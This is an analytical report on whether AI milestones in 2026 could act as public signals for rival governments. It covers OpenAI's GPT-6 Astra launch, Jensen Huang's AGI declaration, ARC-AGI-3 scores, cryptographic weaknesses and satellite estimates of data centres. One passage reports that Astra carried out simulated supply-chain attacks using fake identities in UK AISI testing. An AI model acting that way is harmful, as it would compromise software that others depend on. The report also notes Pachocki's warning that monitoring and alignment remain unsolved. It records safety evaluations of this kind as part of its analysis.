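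The way the clause ended gives some support to the view that AGI has no usable threshold. Microsoft had more access to OpenAI's models and confidential methods than a foreign intelligence service could normally expect, yet it gave up AGI as a trigger in return for fixed dates and a sum of money. This evidence is not decisive, because the companies said they wanted greater predictability, and a date is more predictable than even a well-defined technical milestone.

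A threat of force would have made the clause even less reliable. If China had announced that it would treat a verified declaration of AGI as grounds for an attack, the American government would have wanted OpenAI never to declare AGI, just as Kissinger wanted Israel to keep quiet about its bomb.

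## OpenAI's September 2026 statement that AGI had arrived

Four months after Microsoft and OpenAI dropped AGI from their contract, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company had built it. He welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. This was the best chance so far for a company announcement to become the public event that AI progress otherwise lacks. The official responses on record focused more on Astra's ability to attack computer systems, and none depended on whether Astra was AGI.

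### What OpenAI and Brockman said

News reports differed on whether OpenAI had made the claim. Kagi News (2026), in a machine-written summary that drew partly on Reuters, reported that OpenAI had said Astra crossed the AGI threshold. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the company said only that Astra meaningfully approximated AGI. Android Authority reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI and that Brockman had given a personal opinion.

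OpenAI's own documents support Android Authority's account. The official release, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the most intelligent in the world and the best aligned, meaning the most likely to act as people intend. The release uses "AGI" only in the name of a benchmark. The launch posts collected on the company's forum as *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* use the term only in a phrase about OpenAI's mission. Five days after the launch, OpenAI's finance chief called Astra "a major step forward in AI capability" and made no stronger claim in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026).

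In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said that "we're into the AGI era now" but would not name the model that had begun it. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He also said that people had once expected a single point in time that everyone would agree was AGI, and that it had not happened that way. His comments are useful support for the view that AGI has no threshold, because he helped found OpenAI and had strong commercial reasons to present Astra as a clear break from earlier models.

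Brockman went further at the press briefing on 3 September. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, but he left others to judge for themselves. According to Information Age, he predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes. Axios' headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), attributes Brockman's closing words to the company, although the article makes clear that he was giving his own view.

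Journalists did not agree on OpenAI's definition of AGI either. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) described it as systems generally smarter than humans. Kagi News used the definition in the company's charter, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, wrote that OpenAI had once required AI to match or beat people at all such work. Getting from "most" to "all" could take many years. OpenAI's release included dozens of test results but none from the company's own benchmark of economically valuable work, the test most relevant to its charter.

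### Huang's declaration

Huang made a much plainer claim, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the chief executive of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's computing campus in Abilene, Texas. The chief executive had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Huang's post had more than 10 million views by the next morning.

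Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and invested $30 billion in the company in February. Huang said in the same post that another 400,000 chips were on the way. He therefore had a financial reason to make the claim whether or not it was true.

Huang had declared AGI's arrival twice before, including once to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The test Fridman proposed in March was whether AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang did not mention this test in September. TechSpot reported that he had described AGI as a senseless milestone on Nvidia's most recent earnings call. Sam Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" days before the launch, according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’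 with Astra model release*.

Listeners learn very little from a claim that someone makes repeatedly. Suppose a foreign government put the chance that OpenAI had AGI at 20 per cent, and thought that Huang would announce AGI 95 per cent of the time if OpenAI had it and 80 per cent of the time if it did not. His announcement should then raise the estimate only to 23 per cent. These figures are invented, but a claim from any speaker who would say much the same thing in either case should have a similarly small effect. As a result, governments may also ignore a later claim that is true.

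OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a foreign government better reason to worry. In an essay OpenAI published on the day of Huang's post, he argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He called for extreme caution and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. A company that hopes to sell more AI gains little by calling for its industry to slow down, so this warning was more credible than a boast. But Pachocki described a growing danger and did not identify a point at which it began.

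### Comparing Astra with proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, examined Brockman's and Huang's claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and added that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The society made a small mistake in crediting Brockman's "we're there" remark to the Stratechery interview, which does not contain it.

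The society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over more than seventy years, which differ greatly in what they require. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine must pass for a person in conversation. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed judging AI by whether it could do the jobs people are paid for. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. A system could pass Turing's test without being able to attempt Wozniak's.

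Astra's results covered several of the abilities these tests are meant to measure, but nobody had tested it on others. For the imitation game, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. The society also included a list of ten tasks by the AI critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who regard success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Roytburg's examples of the tasks include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours.

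Experts disagreed about whether the model was AGI. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI had absolutely not reached the level of a well-educated adult, although he found the models astounding. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI despite its nearly perfect score on one version of the test. Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepted a modest version of the claim and accused independent critics of moving the goalposts. It argued that several of Marcus's ten tasks looked more like tests of superintelligence.

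More testing would not settle this, because the dispute is mostly about which abilities AGI requires. India's 1974 test led to a similar argument over the word "weapon", but a government could still have used any nuclear explosion as the threshold. A model release is not an equally obvious threshold, because AI companies release new models every few months.

The society also pointed out that Astra was not OpenAI's most capable system. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had generated the proof, and OpenAI had used Astra to check it. A rival that judged OpenAI's progress by the public release would therefore have underestimated it.

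### What governments did

The American government knew about Astra before its release. In June, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to show the government its latest models in advance. The next month, according to *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (Constantin, 2026), Altman was due to brief the Trump administration on a model that had solved an 80-year-old mathematical problem and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then submitted Astra for review before releasing it. Brockman said that officials did not require any changes.

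This was weaker than official approval. According to The Next Web, an executive order of June 2026 lets developers choose to give government agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release, but it doesn't authorise licensing. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models the order covers. The United States therefore has an official threshold for powerful AI, which can help its officials decide when to pay attention. But foreign governments can't see where the threshold is, so a rival can't use it to judge what would provoke those officials.

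Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Astra and found that it carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2 per cent of simulations. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra created fake identities in these attacks and that the attacks touched no real systems. In August, the European Commission had gained powers to evaluate models already on the market if their documentation was inadequate or the Commission's scientific advisers raised an alarm, and neither condition refers to AGI.

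On the day of the launch, the Pentagon affirmed a ban on Mythos, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, according to Semafor.

None of these actions treated Brockman's remarks as a change in the military balance. They do not reveal what officials in Beijing, Congress or the Pentagon privately thought, and a government that expected a decisive shift might well keep its assessment secret. The United States and China did agree to a dialogue on AI that autumn, but this does not show that either government treated a company's announcement as a reason to use force.

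For defence officials, the more important part of OpenAI's announcement was that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had defined this threshold in advance, officially announced that Astra had reached it, and delayed the release to add safeguards. Its charter had also defined AGI in advance, but OpenAI did not officially announce that Astra met that definition.

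The "Critical" level is also closer to what a rival would fear, since a country with such a model could break into military networks. But OpenAI wrote the definition and judged whether its own model met it. Outsiders could not easily check the result, because the versions on sale refused the most advanced cybersecurity tasks. If OpenAI raised the threshold or stopped publishing its findings, a foreign government could no longer use the level as a marker.

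### How investors reacted

Share prices are another way to judge whether people believed the claim. When American markets reopened on 8 September after a holiday weekend, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, rose 15 per cent. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2 per cent and Nvidia fell 2 per cent. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because Astra put OpenAI back in the lead. The gains therefore reflected competition between AI companies as well as any belief that AGI had arrived.

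Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. Economists often write this as:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth in their consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If γ is about 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds roughly a point to the interest rate, which is Halperin's rule of thumb. If Astra had made investors 10 percentage points more confident that AI would add 5 points to annual growth, long-term real rates should have risen by about half a point.

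Astra in fact had little effect on them. Halperin also cites a paper by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. He takes this as a sign that releases have usually disappointed the market.

This evidence measures hopes for the economy better than fears of war. Frightened investors tend to buy government bonds, which pushes yields down and could hide a rise caused by expectations of growth. Investors might also have expected Astra for months and adjusted their estimates before the launch. Still, these prices show little sign that investors thought the world had changed on 3 September.

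### Why the claim changed so little

OpenAI stood to gain from the excitement. Kagi News reported that the company was preparing for a stock flotation that could value it at $850 billion, and investors may pay more for a company they believe has built AGI. But a company preparing to float also has reason to be careful, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements. This may help explain why Brockman spoke only for himself and OpenAI left AGI out of its official release, although the company has not given that explanation.

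OpenAI also put the model on public sale within days. It charged developers $10 per million tokens, or fragments of words, of input to Astra and $50 per million tokens of output. A foreign intelligence agency working through a front company could have set the model 1,000 tasks, each needing 100,000 tokens of output, for $5,000 plus the cost of the input. The agency would have learned more from the results than from anything Brockman said. The main thing it could not have tested was the advanced hacking abilities that OpenAI reserved for selected partners.

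A public sale also makes a model look less like a secret weapon. If OpenAI's leaders had thought Astra would give the United States a decisive military advantage, they would have had a strong reason not to rent it to customers around the world. A foreign government would have had more cause for alarm if OpenAI had suddenly withdrawn the model or American troops had begun guarding the company's offices. Such steps are costly, so a company or government is unlikely to take them just for publicity.

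The announcement came too late for an attack to prevent Astra. OpenAI had finished training it, and customers were about to use it through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services as well as OpenAI's own. Bombing the Texas campus might have delayed OpenAI's next model, but it would not have removed Astra. A rival would have needed to act during training, before OpenAI publicly claimed that Astra was AGI.

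### Announcements by a government or a secret project

One case cannot rule out that an announcement could lead to war. No government had publicly promised to act if an AI company claimed to have built AGI, so no government's credibility was at stake when Brockman spoke. Kennedy's warnings, by contrast, had made it much harder for him to accept the missiles in Cuba. OpenAI is also based in the United States, whose large nuclear arsenal gives any rival a strong reason not to attack, whatever the company's executives say.

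A rival government's claim might have a greater effect than a company's. If China's leaders announced that a state laboratory had built AGI, American officials could not dismiss it as an attempt to sell shares. They would have to consider whether China's armed forces already had the system, and Congress would demand to know what the president intended to do. But governments exaggerate too. After its 1949 nuclear test, the Soviet Union suggested that it had had the bomb for two years. Without a product to buy and test, other countries would find it much harder to tell whether China was bluffing.

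A secret state project might produce no announcement. Rivals would have to rely on leaks, defectors and signs of unusual computing activity, much as the United States relied on indirect evidence about China's nuclear plants in 1963. The calm response to Astra is weak evidence of how rivals would behave in that case, because OpenAI had given the public a product to test and the American government an early look at it.

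A government could still try to make company announcements matter by threatening in advance to use force if a company declared AGI. Executives in another country would then decide when the government had to act on its threat. Huang could have triggered it with a post on X, and OpenAI's official release shows how easily a company can launch its best public model without calling it AGI.

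## Benchmark records and scientific breakthroughs as signals

A record test score or a mathematical proof is harder to produce than an announcement of AGI, which an executive can make at any time. Such a result might therefore come closer to giving clear public evidence that a threshold has been crossed, as a nuclear test does. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an October 2017 essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known argument that no result will provide such evidence.

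### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky began with an experiment from the 1960s in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Each student looked at the others to judge whether there was an emergency, and nobody wanted to seem foolish.

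A fire alarm solves this problem even though most alarms are false. In a passage quoted in *What's a fire alarm for?*, Yudkowsky points out that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others have heard it too, so they can all leave without embarrassment. Game theorists call this common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows something, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. In 1949 American officials knew about the Soviet bomb before the public did, and Truman's announcement turned their private knowledge into common knowledge.

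In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky expected many signs that AGI was approaching, but thought people would always be able to argue about what those signs meant. Even the inventors of a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes the essay's conclusion that people who wait for an alarm will, at best, act too late to help much.

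The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disagreed in 2020, proposing that achievements such as fully self-driving cars could serve as "canaries in the coal mine" for AGI. A reply on an online forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that AGI might arrive soon after such achievements. Past milestones also support Yudkowsky's view. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as abilities once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent. Machines acquired these abilities without any general agreement that AGI was near.

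Yudkowsky was writing about whether researchers should start work on AI safety, but a government that wants allies to support an attack is in much the same position as the student in the smoky room. The government needs its allies to see the same event and agree on what it means.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Mythos

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and let anyone download it free. On several tests of mathematics and programming, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had first been released four months earlier. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, cost less than $6 million.

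A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, because investors feared AI companies would need fewer chips. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices. In April the United States began to require licences for exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, though officials had been considering tighter controls before R1 appeared. These measures concerned data protection and trade, and none treated R1 as a sign that China was close to a decisive weapon.

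Anthropic's Mythos had a clearer connection with national security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the company, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in a system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access so that they could fix their software.

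Officials again responded defensively. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to warn them about the risk, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model. The Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over how the armed forces could use its models, and was still enforcing a ban on Mythos in September. If American leaders had thought Mythos was a decisive weapon, they would probably have tried harder to settle the dispute.

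A foreign government could download R1 and test it, but it had to judge Mythos mainly from Anthropic's account and from the fixes that software makers published. The fixes proved that the flaws were real, but they did not show whether Mythos could break into a particular military network, which would matter much more to a rival.

### A record score on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of hundreds of small games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply that knowledge to harder levels. When the test came out on 25 March 2026, humans could score 100 per cent and leading AI models scored 0.26 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). François Chollet, who created the series, expected leading models to need about a year to solve it.

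| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | 0.26% | – |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores come from an ARC Prize announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. No government is known to have changed its policy because of the scores.

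In September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called Astra a noticeable "step-function change" in what leading models could do. This need not contradict Mazarr's picture of many small increments, because a score can jump even if the underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose a game requires 20 correct inferences in a row. A model that gets each one right 80 per cent of the time will finish about 1 per cent of its games (0.8²⁰). At 90 per cent it will finish 12 per cent, and at 99 per cent it will finish 82 per cent. A government watching only the final score would see a sudden breakthrough, even if the engineers saw a series of ordinary improvements.

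The jump could still matter, because an army also cares whether a system completes a long task. A model whose cyberattacks went from succeeding 1 per cent of the time to 82 per cent could turn from a nuisance into a serious weapon. But where the score jumps depends on the length of the games, which the test's designers chose for their own purposes.

### How the setup changes the score

Every test needs a harness, the software that passes questions to the model and controls what information the model retains. ARC Prize's standard harness treats all companies' models alike. Between moves, it keeps only the notes the model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning, which puts the model at a disadvantage. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises older material when the record grows too long.

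ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, where it did worse with low effort than with no reasoning, and at least 96.7 per cent on the adapted one. OpenAI used the 99.9 per cent score in its launch material. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison of that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent mixed the two harnesses. On the standard harness alone, the increase from Sol to Astra was still very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

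The choice of harness can even change which company seems to be ahead. In July, Opus 5 easily beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. OpenAI then argued, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, that the test's generic setup had held its model back. ARC Prize defended the standard setup as a fair way to compare models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Strands Agents, a maker of AI tools, later reported in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 5 had scored 99.95 per cent with the company's own harness.

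Researchers comparing models need scores from a common harness. A government worried about an attack should pay more attention to the adapted score, since a rival's armed forces would use the best software they could get. But that software might be secret, and engineers can improve it without training a new model, so a country could become more dangerous without any new model for its rivals to notice.

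### Uneven abilities and expiring tests

Success on one test is a poor guide to success on another. All three versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In October 2026 the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5 per cent on the first version, 78.1 per cent on the second and only 5.81 per cent on the third, according to ARC Prize. Someone who saw only the first score would have placed the model close to the leading American models.

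GPT-6.2 Astra was uneven in a different way. Mowshowitz found that it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！* (2026; roughly "OpenAI crashes"), a Chinese article about the launch, reported the perfect ARC score but gave readers reasons to discount it by leading with complaints from early testers, one of whom called the launch OpenAI's worst ever.

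In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the critic Marcus (2026) called the September model's ARC score impressive but expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems governments and armies face.

Designers also have to replace a benchmark once the best models all score near the maximum, because the scores no longer show which model is better. ARC Prize announced the second version of its test, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The best commercial model it had verified by that December scored 37.6 per cent, and GPT-5.6 reached 92.5 per cent the following July. The third version was already out by then, and Astra took just over five months to score close to 100 per cent on it. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A government that had chosen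 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 as its threshold would have seen several models pass it within months, while researchers moved on to a harder test.

### Weaknesses in encryption

The results that bore most directly on security came in late 2026 and concerned cryptography. Much of the internet relies on systems such as RSA, which are safe only if nobody can quickly solve certain mathematical problems. One is finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. A powerful quantum computer could do this, so the American standards agency NIST has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. The main ones depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

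On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack, found with unreleased Claude models, on some of these lattice problems (Otto, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, 2026). A group of cryptographers assessed the attack the same day. Their paper, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), found that against the current standards the attack would take vastly more computation than the best older attacks, which are already far from feasible. The attack is important because of how the computation it needs grows with the size of the lattice.

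A simplified example with invented formulas shows how a slower attack can still be a breakthrough. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a lattice of size n, and the new one takes 2 to the power of (log₂ n)³. At a size of 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2⁵¹². At a size of 4,096, the old attack takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one takes only 2¹⁷²⁸. Both attacks are still infeasible at that size, but enlarging the lattice would add much less protection than designers expected. CIRG thought researchers would probably improve the attack soon, and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems while making it easy to replace any one system.

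Two days later the American government disclosed a separate and more pressing problem. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography already in use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told those who run the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their migration to post-quantum cryptography. This came a month before a deadline described in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

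The agencies did not name the affected systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Cloudflare and seven other large technology companies backed the government's advice. A cryptographer told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". On 3 December NIST (2026) said it still had confidence in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

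In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the American government (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies now plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

Officials told people to replace vulnerable systems. This advice was useful whatever anyone thought about AGI, because the discoveries bore directly on security. Replacing the systems reduces what an attacker can gain, and a government can begin without deciding how close a rival is to AGI. It also costs far less than a war, so much weaker evidence can justify it.

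*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. After the announcements, a foreign government therefore still could not tell whether American agencies could read its messages or, if so, for how long.

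The most alarming cryptographic breakthrough might go unreported, because a government that could break its rivals' codes would usually want to hide the fact so that they wouldn't change them. Britain kept its wartime success against the German Enigma machine largely secret until the 1970s.

Yet cryptography allows an unusually clear public demonstration. A laboratory could publish the two prime factors of the 617-digit number that the company RSA set as a challenge. Anyone with a computer could check them by multiplying, and the laboratory would not have to reveal its method. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered such a demonstration for the weaknesses it reported.

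### How strongly a result should change a rival's estimate

Like Huang's declaration, a record score is weak evidence if it would probably have come anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is near a decisive capability, meaning one that would let the rival disarm or overpower other countries.

The rival then announces a record benchmark score. The government would expect such a record 90 per cent of the time if the rival were near a decisive capability (the hit rate), and 60 per cent of the time if it were not (the false-alarm rate). The false-alarm rate is high because AI companies often set records. In 1,000 similar situations, the rival would be near in 100 and would announce a record in 90 of those. In the other 900, it would announce a record 540 times. Only 90 of the 630 records would come from a rival that was near,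 so the government should raise its estimate from 10 to about 14 per cent.

If the false-alarm rate is instead 0.1 per cent, fewer than one of the 900 harmless cases would produce the signal, and the estimate should rise to about 99 per cent. The hit rate is the same in both examples, so only the false-alarm rate explains the difference. In the earlier example of states A and B, attacking was A's better choice if it put the chance of a secret weapons programme above about 43 per cent. For a government with the same payoffs, the weak signal would leave the estimate far below that level, while the strong one would raise it far above.

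Four independent records, each a weak signal with the same hit and false-alarm rates, would together raise the estimate from 10 to 36 per cent. But AI records are rarely independent, because one better model can break many of them in the same week. A government that counted each record separately would end up with too high an estimate.

A nuclear test is nearly conclusive evidence that a country has a nuclear device. Publishing the factors of RSA's challenge number would be similarly strong evidence that whoever published them can break some codes. It would be much weaker evidence of a decisive military capability, since a country that can read its rival's messages may still be unable to disarm that rival.

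### Sputnik and the power of a misleading signal

Leaders and voters do not always weigh evidence this way, and a result does not have to be accurate to stand out. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It weighed 84 kilograms and did little except send out radio beeps, but people around the world could pick them up with ordinary amateur equipment, so the launch created common knowledge almost at once.

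The rocket that launched Sputnik was more important than the satellite, because the Soviet Union had designed it to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Yet when Moscow announced a successful long-range test in August 1957, the Western public reacted much less. The reaction to DeepSeek also lagged behind the technical news. DeepSeek published V3 and its low training cost in December 2024, but investors panicked a month later, when R1 was in the news and DeepSeek's app had topped Apple's American download chart. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

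President Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not add to his worries about national security. Many Americans disagreed, and politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was in fact ahead. By late 1961 it had dozens of operational intercontinental missiles, while the Soviet Union had only a handful. Sputnik had shown that Soviet engineers could build a powerful rocket, but it was weak evidence of how many they had built.

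A benchmark record could mislead in the same way, by leading the public to believe that a rival has a weapon when it has only an impressive model. Yudkowsky's argument is weakest here, because people can converge on a signal that experts consider poor. But the United States responded to Sputnik by spending more on missiles, space and scientific education. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, so attacking it would have been extremely dangerous however alarmed the public was. The missile build-up also carried risks, and many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to offset the American lead.

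## Large AI data centres as a physical marker

The companies that train leading AI models decide what to announce and which test scores to publish, but they cannot easily hide the buildings that hold their chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which need a great deal of electricity and large cooling systems. Such a data centre is the closest thing in AI to a uranium enrichment plant, because it has a fixed location, takes months or years to build and is vulnerable to bombs. Some proposals for deterring a rival's bid for AGI rely on threats to sabotage these sites, and *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report that raises the idea of bombing Chinese data centres.

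The size of these sites is related to progress in AI. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the training compute of the most notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010, mainly because developers used larger machines. A government that tracks a rival's data centres is therefore tracking one of the main inputs to its AI.

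### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes estimates of the power and computing capacity of large AI data centres. It learns of sites through news reports, company statements and building permits, then buys satellite photographs of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: rows of cooling units on or around the building, backup diesel generators and a nearby electrical substation.

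The cooling units are especially useful. Almost all the electricity that a chip consumes turns into heat, so analysts can estimate the power of a site by counting its fans and measuring their width:

IT power = (capacity of one cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The analysts then work out how many chips the IT power could run. If they don't know which chips are inside, they infer the type from what the owner has recently bought, allowing a few months between sale and installation.

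Suppose a site has 209 megawatts of IT power and its chips draw 1,200 watts each. For each watt a chip draws, Epoch AI usually allows another 0.74 watts for supporting equipment, so the site could run 100,000 chips. If they are Nvidia's B200s, each equivalent to about two and a half older H100s, the site's capacity is about 250,000 H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses to compare sites. The largest Chinese site it has measured draws slightly more power, 221 megawatts, but has only about half that capacity because it probably uses Huawei's Ascend chips.

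Satellite images can also show whether a building is running. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured ghost images in the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a data centre in Inner Mongolia, uses these ghost images, along with water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside, to work out when each building opened. At another Chinese site, snow in some of the fan holes suggested that those units were off.

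A government has spies and better satellites, so it should see more than Epoch AI can, but some uncertainties would remain. Epoch AI estimates that 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because its analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. The contracts showing which company uses a site are often secret. Epoch AI's database covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent.

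### The largest American and Chinese sites

In late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data centre by power and computing capacity. It belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The five largest sites are all in the United States, and the biggest has about 12 times the capacity of the Chinese site in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

| Site | Country | IT power | H100-equivalents |
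|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | United States | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | United States | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | United States | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | United States | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | 221 MW | 123,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 170 MW | 81,000 |
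| Huawei Wuhu | China | 197 MW | 53,000 |
| Envision Galaxy | China | 118 MW | 48,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 169 MW | 32,000 |

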